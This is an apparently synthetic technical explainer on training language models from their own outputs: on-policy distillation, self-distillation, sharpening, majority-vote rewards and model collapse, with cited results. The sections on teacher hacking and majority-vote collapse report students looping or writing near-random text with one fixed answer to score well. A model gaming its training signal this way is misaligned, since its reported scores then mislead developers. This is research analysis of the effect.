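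Developers have no published threshold for judging whether a stronger model's data will help or hurt a particular student. A short trial can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B's programming scores initially fell even with TESSY's data and did not recover until the third of nine passes, so a developer who stopped after one pass would have rejected data that eventually helped.

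## Distillation on the student's own text

TESSY improved its student by having it write part of the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes all of the text, and the teacher only supplies next-token probabilities for it. The training signal still comes from the teacher, but it applies to the kind of text the student will produce on its own, including text with mistakes.

### What a teacher's text leaves out

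A student that trains only on a teacher's solutions practices continuing good work. When it writes its own solutions, it eventually makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't make, and then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. This makes further mistakes more likely, a problem known as compounding error.

The problem grows faster than the length of the answer. Suppose each step of a solution has a 1% chance of being a mistake that puts the student in a situation the teacher's text doesn't cover. In a 20-step solution, an average of 1.8 steps come after the first such mistake. In a 200-step solution, the average is 113. Making the solution ten times as long produces about 63 times as many steps in unfamiliar situations, so long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable.

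Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, had a remedy by 2010 called DAgger. It lets the learner act and has the expert evaluate the situations the learner gets into. Two papers from 2023 applied this principle to language models. *MiniLLM* minimised reverse KL on text sampled from the student, and Agarwal and colleagues set out generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), in which the developer chooses the divergence.

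### One training step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's technical article from October 2025, describes a simple version:

1. The student gets a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the question and answer in one pass, which gives its probability for each token the student wrote.
3. The program gives each token the weight $A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.
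4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive weights more probable and tokens with negative weights less probable.

On average over the tokens the student might pick, $A_t$ is minus the reverse KL divergence at that position, so the updates pull the student towards the teacher. In this invented example, a student works out 17 × 24 and makes a mistake in the second line:

| What the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Weight |
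|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = **340** | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.09 |
| 17 × 4 = **58** | 0.30 | 0.001 | −5.70 |
| 340 + 58 = **398** | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

Nearly all of the correction falls on the 58. The final answer, 398, is also wrong, but its weight is slightly positive because it is the correct sum of the two numbers before it. Thinking Machines Lab observed the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The large penalties fell on tokens that began misguided phrases, and the wrong final answer got none.

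With one reward for the whole answer, every token has the same weight. If three of sixteen attempts are correct, a baseline gives every token of a wrong answer about −0.19, including the correct 340. A right-or-wrong mark also carries at most one bit, however long the answer is, whereas the teacher's feedback grows with the number of tokens. Much of that feedback is close to zero, though, so there are fewer useful corrections than scores.

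In this version, each token's weight doesn't depend on how that token affects the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from taking later tokens into account. Ignoring them also saves computation, because the teacher can score unfinished answers.

### Cost and score comparisons from 2025

The technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from similar starting points. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these figures from it:

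| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation got better scores with a tenth of the chip time. But it needed a strong teacher, and the 1,800 chip-hours presumably don't include the time spent training that teacher.

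In its own test, Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 teacher-written answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from its results, the company estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would take about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them.

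Those ratios cover only the last ten points. Including the initial fine-tuning on both sides reduces the saving to a factor of about 3.4 or 4.4. The comparison also assumes that the trend continues to 2 million prompts, because nobody ran that training.

A separate experiment by Thinking Machines Lab compared the computation needed to find a way to solve problems with the computation needed to copy it. The lab trained a base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The student matched the teacher's performance in fewer than ten steps of distillation, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Reinforcement learning was still needed to produce the teacher.

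### Does the text have to be new?

Generating new student text for every update is slow. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a method that collects the student's answers and the teacher's scores once and reuses them throughout training. It gives more weight to answers that the student seems able to learn from. On several mathematics and programming tests, the method matched or beat others that kept generating new text. It took about 22 chip-hours, while the others took 36 to 48.

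Another approach keeps the teacher's text but gives more weight to tokens the student might plausibly have written. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this narrows the gap with training on student-written text, but doesn't claim to close it. Resemblance to the student's own text seems to matter more than whether the student just wrote it.

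### Use by developers, and where the gains stop

The 2026 technical reports for Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.ai's GLM-5 describe using on-policy distillation in the models' later training. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites work on combining several specialised teachers in one model. For example, a developer can train one teacher in mathematics and another in programming, then have a student write answers in both subjects and use the relevant teacher to score each answer.

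VESSL AI, an infrastructure vendor, lists problems with the alternatives to the multi-teacher method. Averaging the specialists' weights is unstable, fine-tuning on their answers brings back compounding error, training one model on everything at once lets the subjects interfere with each other, and training on one subject after another causes forgetting. The list draws on a paper that proposes the multi-teacher method, so it isn't an independent comparison. Training software is also beginning to support the method. In *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), the research group LMSYS describes its support and a test in which a model learned a teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance.

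Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, found that distilled students improved quickly, then levelled off or got worse, especially when the teacher came from another model family. Students trained with reinforcement learning improved more slowly but kept improving. Sampling eight answers per question instead of one made little difference to distillation, so noise probably didn't cause the stall or decline.

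A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student, much as with the capacity gap in ordinary distillation. Fang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 student with each of two teachers from the same family. The teachers averaged 62.0% and 73.8% on six mathematics tests, but their students scored 42.9% and 43.2%. A teacher from the MiMo family produced a student that scored 50.7%, so coming from a different family isn't always a disadvantage.

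*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes two conditions for successful distillation that may explain these results. The teacher and student should reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must offer something the student hasn't seen in training. A teacher that scores higher than the student on tests isn't guaranteed to meet either condition.

### A model as its own teacher

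A developer may have examples of good answers but no stronger model to act as teacher. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses such demonstrations for on-policy training. The teacher is the moving average of the student's weights described earlier. Its prompt includes a demonstration and an instruction to write its own response. The student writes one answer per question without seeing the demonstration, and the teacher scores it.

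If $c$ is the demonstration and $\pi$ the model, this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody had to write:

$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

An answer earns a high reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. For example, if the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the reward is ln 5, or about 1.6. The reward is useful only if showing the model a demonstration changes its behaviour in roughly the way good training would, which is not the case for small models. On chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but did 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion.

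In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment on recent events, the articles described natural disasters from 2025. The table's "indirect" questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depend on the new facts without mentioning them.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
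| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite even, because SDFT's teacher had both the article and an answer in its prompt, while fine-tuning used only the answer. SDFT scored 75% when the teacher had only the article and lower when it had only the answer, both below fine-tuning's 80%. Its advantage on this task came from using the article as well as the answer.

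SDFT also did better than fine-tuning on chemistry questions, choosing software tools and medical reasoning. The improvement held when the model had up to 128 attempts per question, which suggests that training didn't just make it more consistent at what it could already do. For the medical questions, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on demonstrations that gave answers without reasoning. Fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%, as the model copied the brief answers. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

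The method takes about four times as long as fine-tuning. It also worked poorly for turning an ordinary model into one that writes out its reasoning, probably because a demonstration in the prompt can't change the teacher's behavior that much.

### Why a model's own text may reduce forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on the three skills in turn. The model kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. SDFT was also the only method they tested that avoided a significant loss on six tests of general ability after training on a single skill.

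One explanation is that fine-tuning on text from another source changes the model most at tokens the model would rarely produce, and these large changes can disturb unrelated abilities. The student's own text contains mostly tokens that already have high probability under the model, so training shifts probability among likely tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, for the finding that models forget less if they stay close to their original distribution.

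Thinking Machines Lab tested whether the text alone is enough by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on answers the model had written itself. At every practical learning rate, the model got worse at following instructions. Training on unfiltered samples still moves the weights a little at random, and after that the stored answers no longer come from the current model.

On-policy distillation avoids this particular problem. If the teacher is a fixed copy of the student, $A_t$ is zero for every token until the two differ, so chance has nothing to act on. Once they do differ, the teacher pulls the student back. Thinking Machines Lab used that pull to repair a model that it had fine-tuned on internal company documents:

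| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% its own chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in the model's own chat answers prevented most of the damage and worked better than mixing in answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which supports the explanation based on the model's own text. But no mixture fully preserved the original score, and recovering most of the remaining loss required a fixed teacher.

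SDFT's teacher changes along with the student, so it can't pull the student all the way back to where it began. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that many small updates can still add up to a large change. If a token's probability moves by a tenth of a percentage point per update in the same direction, it has moved by 50 percentage points after 500 updates.

Their method changes SDFT in two ways. First, at each token the student moves towards a compromise between its own distribution $P$ and the teacher's $T$:

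$$Q(v) \propto P(v)^{1-\lambda}\, T(v)^{\lambda}$$

If the student splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens and the teacher splits it 0.1 to 0.9, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a target of 0.29 to 0.71. The program sets $\lambda$ separately at each token so that the target contains a chosen amount of the teacher's information. The loss also includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model.

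With these changes, 73% of general test results stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. Accuracy on the new skills was also higher than SDFT's in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other. SDFT and this modified version both train on the student's own text, so that can't explain their difference in retention.

The evidence therefore suggests that staying close to the original model is the main protection against forgetting, and that training on the student's own text is one way to stay close. No experiment has yet separated the two. Shenfeld and colleagues got worse results when they trained students on text written by SDFT's teacher than on the student's own text, but they report this for performance on the new task, not for forgetting.

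### Self-teachers that harm reasoning models

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested self-teachers on five models that reason at length before answering. The teacher's prompt included the full solution to each mathematics problem. All five models' average scores across three competition tests fell, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same pattern.

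To find the cause, Kaur and colleagues compared several teachers for the smallest student, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution in its prompt | 35.0% |
| The student's own model with the solution in its prompt | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped until the researchers gave it the solution, so the solution caused at least part of the harm. The researchers explain this through words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which often mark a point where a reasoning model reconsiders. A teacher without the solution supported these words in the student's text, while a teacher with the solution penalised them because it already had a route to the answer and did not need another. The student then learned to reconsider less, even though it would not have the solution during the test.

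The training did the most damage when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did the same or worse, because they stopped reasoning earlier. Short training texts weren't the only cause, since the larger teacher improved results with texts limited to the same length.

Two differences may explain why Shenfeld and colleagues got a large gain with a reasoning model, which seems to contradict this result. Their demonstrations contained no worked reasoning, and Kaur and colleagues found that showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. The medical answers were also much shorter than the 38,912 tokens allowed in the mathematics tests, so there may have been less extended reasoning to lose.

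### What a self-teacher should see

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, tried five kinds of information in the teacher's prompt: the full solution, the bare answer, and three kinds of short hint from a larger model. One kind named a useful method, another gave a way of looking at the problem, and the third gave only the problem's category. The full solutions averaged 657 tokens, while the three kinds of hint averaged between 18 and 39. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

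| What the teacher sees | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Way of looking at the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The smallest student did best with the full solution, and the larger ones did better with a hint. The differences are small. For the student with 4 billion weights, the best hint led by about 15 correct answers out of 1,080. Each figure also uses the best of eight checkpoints on each test, which inflates the measured gain over no training as well. Training with three random seeds did confirm an average advantage in the two larger models for hints giving the category and the way of looking at the problem.

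It's surprising that a self-teacher helped here, since Kaur and colleagues saw the same family of models get worse. It probably helped because Tian and colleagues switched off the student's long reasoning while it wrote its training answers, though the teacher kept its reasoning format. Kaur and colleagues also found almost no decline when they switched off long reasoning during training. An 18-token category gives little information about any particular problem, so some of the gain may come from the difference in format between student and teacher rather than from the hint.

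Hints can also leak the answer. Tian and colleagues told the model writing the hints not to include the answer, and an automated search found no copies of it. Another model checked the hints for 1,200 problems to see whether they gave the answer in an equivalent form. It found leaks in 1.4% of the method hints, and in 4.2% when the much smaller Qwen3-8B had written them. Leaks are unlikely to explain the results, because teachers that saw the whole answer did no better than teachers that saw a category. Leaks would matter more in an experiment meant to show that a teacher can work without the answer.

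### When agreeing with the teacher doesn't help

In teacher hacking, a student gets closer to its teacher by the measure used in training without getting better at the task. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour. But that probability depends on the preceding text, which the student writes in on-policy distillation.

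*Mismatch Matters* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, most language models predict that it will appear again, so when a student is stuck in a loop, its predictions match the teacher's almost perfectly. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. Suppose the divergence is normally 0.2 per token, but falls by that factor when the student starts looping 200 tokens into a 1,000-token answer. The average drops to about 0.04, and a developer who watches only this number would think the student had improved. It is less clear how students get into such loops, and *Mismatch Matters* only conjectures that training itself encourages them.

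Even without loops, disagreement between teacher and student is only a rough guide to what the student should learn. Fang and colleagues found that the average difference was 3.5 times larger for style tokens, such as formatting and connecting phrases, than for mathematical tokens. But the mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they received roughly twice as much correction in total.

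Fang and colleagues' remedy sets the size of each correction by how far the student has moved from its own base model, and applies the correction only if the teacher favours the same direction. For the 1.7-billion-weight student with the weaker Qwen3 teacher, this raised the average from 42.9% to 52.6%.

In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) measured the usefulness of individual steps directly. They took 30,000 steps from a student's solutions and had the student finish each solution 128 times from three points: before the step, after its own step, and after a replacement step from the teacher. The table shows how each kind of step changed the student's chance of a correct answer.

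| Original solution | Student's own step | Teacher's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3.2 points | +0.7 points |
| Wrong | −2.1 points | +6.4 points |

The teacher's steps were valuable when the student was failing, but the student's own steps helped more when it was on its way to a correct answer. He and Li therefore use ordinary rewards for correct solutions and the teacher's feedback for wrong ones. This did better than either source alone and earlier combinations of the two.

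### Preparing a teacher for a student's mistakes

Despite those average gains, teachers are worse at continuing a student's work than at solving problems from scratch. Prep-OPD, the method in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, therefore uses the teacher trained on students' partial solutions, which it learned to finish without changing what the student had written.

The trained teacher then does two jobs during distillation. It scores the text, as usual, and it sometimes takes over the writing. This happens when the teacher's most likely next token is one that signals reconsideration and no such token is among the student's top five. The teacher writes that token and a short continuation, and the student carries on from there. With a student of 1.7 billion weights, average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was:

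| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 30.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4% |
| Distillation with takeovers by an ordinary teacher (Relay-OPD) | 45.4% |
| Distillation with takeovers by the prepared teacher (Prep-OPD) | 47.7% |

Most of the 8.3-point improvement over ordinary on-policy distillation came with the takeovers, and preparing the teacher added the last 2.3 points. That smaller gain persisted when the researchers repeated both methods with three random seeds. The same prepared teacher also helped a student with 0.6 billion weights, although it had been trained only on the larger student's mistakes.

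## What a model can gain from its own outputs, and when repeated self-training degrades it

SDFT's teacher has a demonstration that the student lacks. Some methods have no demonstration and no stronger teacher, and train a model only on what it writes itself. A simple argument suggests that they can't work:

1. A model's outputs contain nothing beyond its weights and its inputs.
2. Training can't add information that the training data lacks.
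3. So a model can't improve by training on its own outputs.

The argument resembles a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $\theta$ the model's weights and $Y$ its outputs. If the facts can affect the outputs only through the weights, then

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;\theta)$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training can't create information. They deny that this rules out improvement.

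### What the argument leaves out

The claim about outputs is true, but outputs can also draw on the model's inputs. When SEAL's model lists the implications of a passage, the list carries information from the passage that the weights may lack. The result of a program that the model runs can add information in the same way. The inequality doesn't apply in these cases because some of the information comes from outside the weights.

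The claim about training data is also true, but choosing which outputs to keep changes the data. If one attempt in 16 passes a check, each kept attempt conveys $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits about the check. If half pass, it conveys 1 bit, and if all pass, it conveys nothing. This information is only as accurate as the check, so a model would also learn the errors in a faulty answer key.

Even without new documents or checks, a model can gain from its own outputs, because training can improve its ability without adding information. The clues of a sudoku determine its solution, so in this sense the solution adds no information, but finding it takes work. If a model can find a good answer by writing 50 attempts and comparing them, training on the winners may teach it to write such an answer the first time. The model then needs much less computation to reach a good answer, though it has learned no new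 facts. *SeRL* (2025) aims to make a single response after training as accurate as a majority vote over many responses was before.

### Early systems with an outside check

STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) has a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and keeps the reasoning that reaches the correct final answer (*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). STaR can also use questions the model fails, because a model given the right answer can often write plausible reasoning that leads to it, which then becomes training data (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The known answers therefore give STaR outside information in two ways, since it uses them to select attempts and includes them in the prompt for questions the model failed.

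ReST-EM, the filtered self-training method that Singh and colleagues tested on PaLM 2, also depends on an outside check. Repeating the process helped only slightly on MATH and made the programming results worse. The small gain from repetition fits the information argument. Once a model passes a check 90% of the time, each kept attempt conveys only 0.15 bits, so the model can learn less and less from a fixed set of problems.

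### Judging compared with generating

If nobody supplies a check, the model can try to judge its own answers. This helps only if it judges better than it generates. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the difference as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of generator $f$, and $J(f_g)$ is its accuracy after judge $g$ has filtered or reweighted the answers. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

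For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57% of the kept answers are right and the gap is 17 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, whatever that rate was.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families. The table shows some of their results for the Qwen2 models:

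| Task | Weights | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia result fits the sceptic's prediction, since a model that doesn't know who won a prize can't recognise the winner's name either. Only the largest models could check sudoku grids reliably enough to improve, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one in. On school mathematics, the smallest models also failed to improve on their own answers.

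When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. In the two smaller models, part of the first round's gain came merely from learning the required answer format. Single attempts became more accurate over the rounds, but the chance of finding at least one right answer in many attempts fell, probably because the model had rejected some rare but correct answers.

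Training a model to judge might delay this. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check its own solutions made it better at solving problems, but that training it to solve problems didn't improve its checking.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. The rating can simply be the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

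A model needs training to produce its own most likely answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, there are ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and misses its most likely answer. Computing the probability of a given text is easy, but finding the most likely text can require searching a huge number of them.

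Huang and colleagues tested whether training can replace the search. They sampled 50 answers per question, kept the one with the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on the results. No answer key was involved. They compared the trained model's accuracy with that of the original model when it always picks the likeliest next token:

| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
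| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Logic puzzles (ProntoQA) | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising without training, tried several training settings, and reported the best checkpoint. The Mistral figure also has an uncertainty of 5.6 points. Even so, the experiment contradicts the claim that a model can't gain anything from its own unchecked outputs.

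The theory also shows where sharpening becomes too expensive. If $y^*(x)$ is the model's likeliest answer to prompt $x$, the relevant quantity is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x \left( \frac{1}{p_\theta(y^*(x) \mid x)} \right)$$

If that answer has a probability of 0.01 for every prompt, $C$ is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that works by sampling and scoring answers needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but the proof requires further assumptions about the model.

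Sharpening also assumes that the most likely answers are good ones. In some tests without fine-tuning, accuracy fell as the number of samples increased. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, selection favoured short answers, which have higher probabilities but leave out the reasoning.

### Majority vote as the only reward

Voting is another way for a model to rate its own answers, and it amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If the model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a vote over 15 attempts is right 79% of the time. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote is right 21% of the time.

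In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every answer that agreed with the most common one earned a reward of 1. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems essentially matched that of a model trained with the true answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 competition problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained with the true answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training.

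On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Giving the same answer every time maximizes this reward, which is based on how often the model's answers agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. A 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

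He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain how the vote feeds on itself. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model, training to completion on one round's votes would change $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the favoured answer's probability converges to 1 even if the answer is wrong.

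He and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. It changed a wrong answer to a right one twice and a right answer to a wrong one once.

### Other confidence rewards, and ways to delay collapse

Different measures of confidence fail in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer favours short answers, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred have 0.00003. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token leads to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. He et al. tuned five such rewards separately and found that majority voting and a measure called self-certainty delayed collapse the longest. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed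 after about 1,000 steps.

In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while models trained on 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model soon agrees with itself on all of them, after which the reward no longer changes it. With a steady supply of new problems, the reward keeps pushing the model toward a single answer it can give to every question.

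He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on other problems still improved, which it can't have learned from the answers. Sharpening may carry over to problems where the model's preferred answers are more often correct, or the model may have picked up useful formatting habits, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

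Shafayat and colleagues got good results from three precautions:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. About 170 problems were enough.
- They trained only on the third of the problems where the model agreed with itself most, which delayed the collapse considerably.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training was stable and the accuracy was comparable.

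Other researchers change the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes across rephrased versions of a question and reports stable accuracy where accuracy under ordinary voting fell sharply. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that directly maximising self-certainty led to collapse, while using it only to weight answers relative to one another kept training stable. This is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that self-certainty eventually fails, because the length of training affects both results.

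There is no agreed rule for when self-training will work, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question as unsettled. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats voting as a race between the leading answers and claims to predict, before training, on which questions that race is still open. In tests by He and colleagues on seven models, those that took longer to collapse under self-training also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The researchers therefore use time to collapse as a diagnostic, and measuring it took less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models with reinforcement learning.

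He and colleagues see more promise in rewards based on checking. In one experiment, models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a target value, then judge their own expressions. Rewarding models based on these judgments worked much better than rewarding confidence, and the score of an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion weights rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. They class this as an external reward, which seems wrong because the same model gives the verdict. A true outside check would be a program that evaluated the expression. The result is better evidence for Song and colleagues' account, since evaluating an expression is far easier than finding one.

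### Model collapse

Researchers also use "collapse" for a different problem, which can occur without any reward. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024), defines model collapse as a progressive loss of performance and diversity in models that train repeatedly on their own output. In the simplest case, sampling error causes this loss.

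A normal distribution is enough to show it. Suppose the real data has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In each round, a program draws 100 samples from the current distribution, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these as the next distribution. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the calculated variance is on average 99% of the variance they came from. After $t$ rounds,

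$$\mathbb{E}(\sigma_t^2) = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t$$

and after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.37. Most runs do worse than that, because a few runs with a high variance pull up the average. The median is about 0.13. The mean also wanders, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Rare values disappear first. A value at least three standard deviations from the mean initially has a one-in-370 chance of being drawn. If the variance falls to about 0.37 and the mean stays the same, that chance drops to about one in 1.4 million. In a language model, the equivalent of such a value might be an unusual word or an uncommon way to solve a problem.

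The standard correction of dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the average variance at 1, but the median variance still falls by about 1% a round. Once a run has lost variety by chance, nothing in the data can restore it.

### Adding synthetic data to real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that collapse is inevitable, and proposed accumulating real and synthetic data instead of replacing the old data each time. In the normal example, this means fitting each new distribution to every sample so far, including the original 100 real ones. The expected variance in round $k$ then shrinks by a factor of only

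$$1 - \frac{1}{100\,k^2}$$

These reductions get small so quickly that their total effect is limited.

| Data for each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new samples | 37% | Falls to zero |
| New samples only, but 100 more each round | 95% | Falls to zero, very slowly |
| All samples so far, including the real ones | 98% | Stays at about 98% |

The pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what happens to the old data. The middle row matters for a fair comparison because the accumulated set holds 10,000 samples by round 100. Much of the improvement over 37% comes from that size, but keeping the old samples, whether real or synthetic, stops the decline altogether.

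Accumulation prevents collapse, but it doesn't make synthetic data informative. In the example, adding 9,900 synthetic samples to the 100 real ones raises the expected squared error of the estimated mean to about 1.6 times what it would be with the real samples alone. A developer who keeps all the human text and adds unfiltered model output should probably expect some harm, rather than a collapse, unless the new text is useful for some other reason.

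### Verified data

Filtered synthetic data can improve a model. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset did much better than unverified synthetic data and sometimes better than a full set of human-written data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines whether such gains last when the process repeats in linear regression, where the answer depends partly on the verifier's bias and on how strictly it selects.

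Bias matters because repeated filtering pulls the model towards the values the verifier accepts most often. Suppose the true mean is 0 but the verifier accepts a sample $x$ with probability $e^{-(x-0.5)^2/2}$, which is highest at 0.5. Even with no sampling error, the model's mean after $t$ rounds is $0.5\,t/(t+1)$ and its variance is $1/(t+1)$. The mean is 0.25 after one round and 0.45 after nine, by which point the variance has fallen by 90%.

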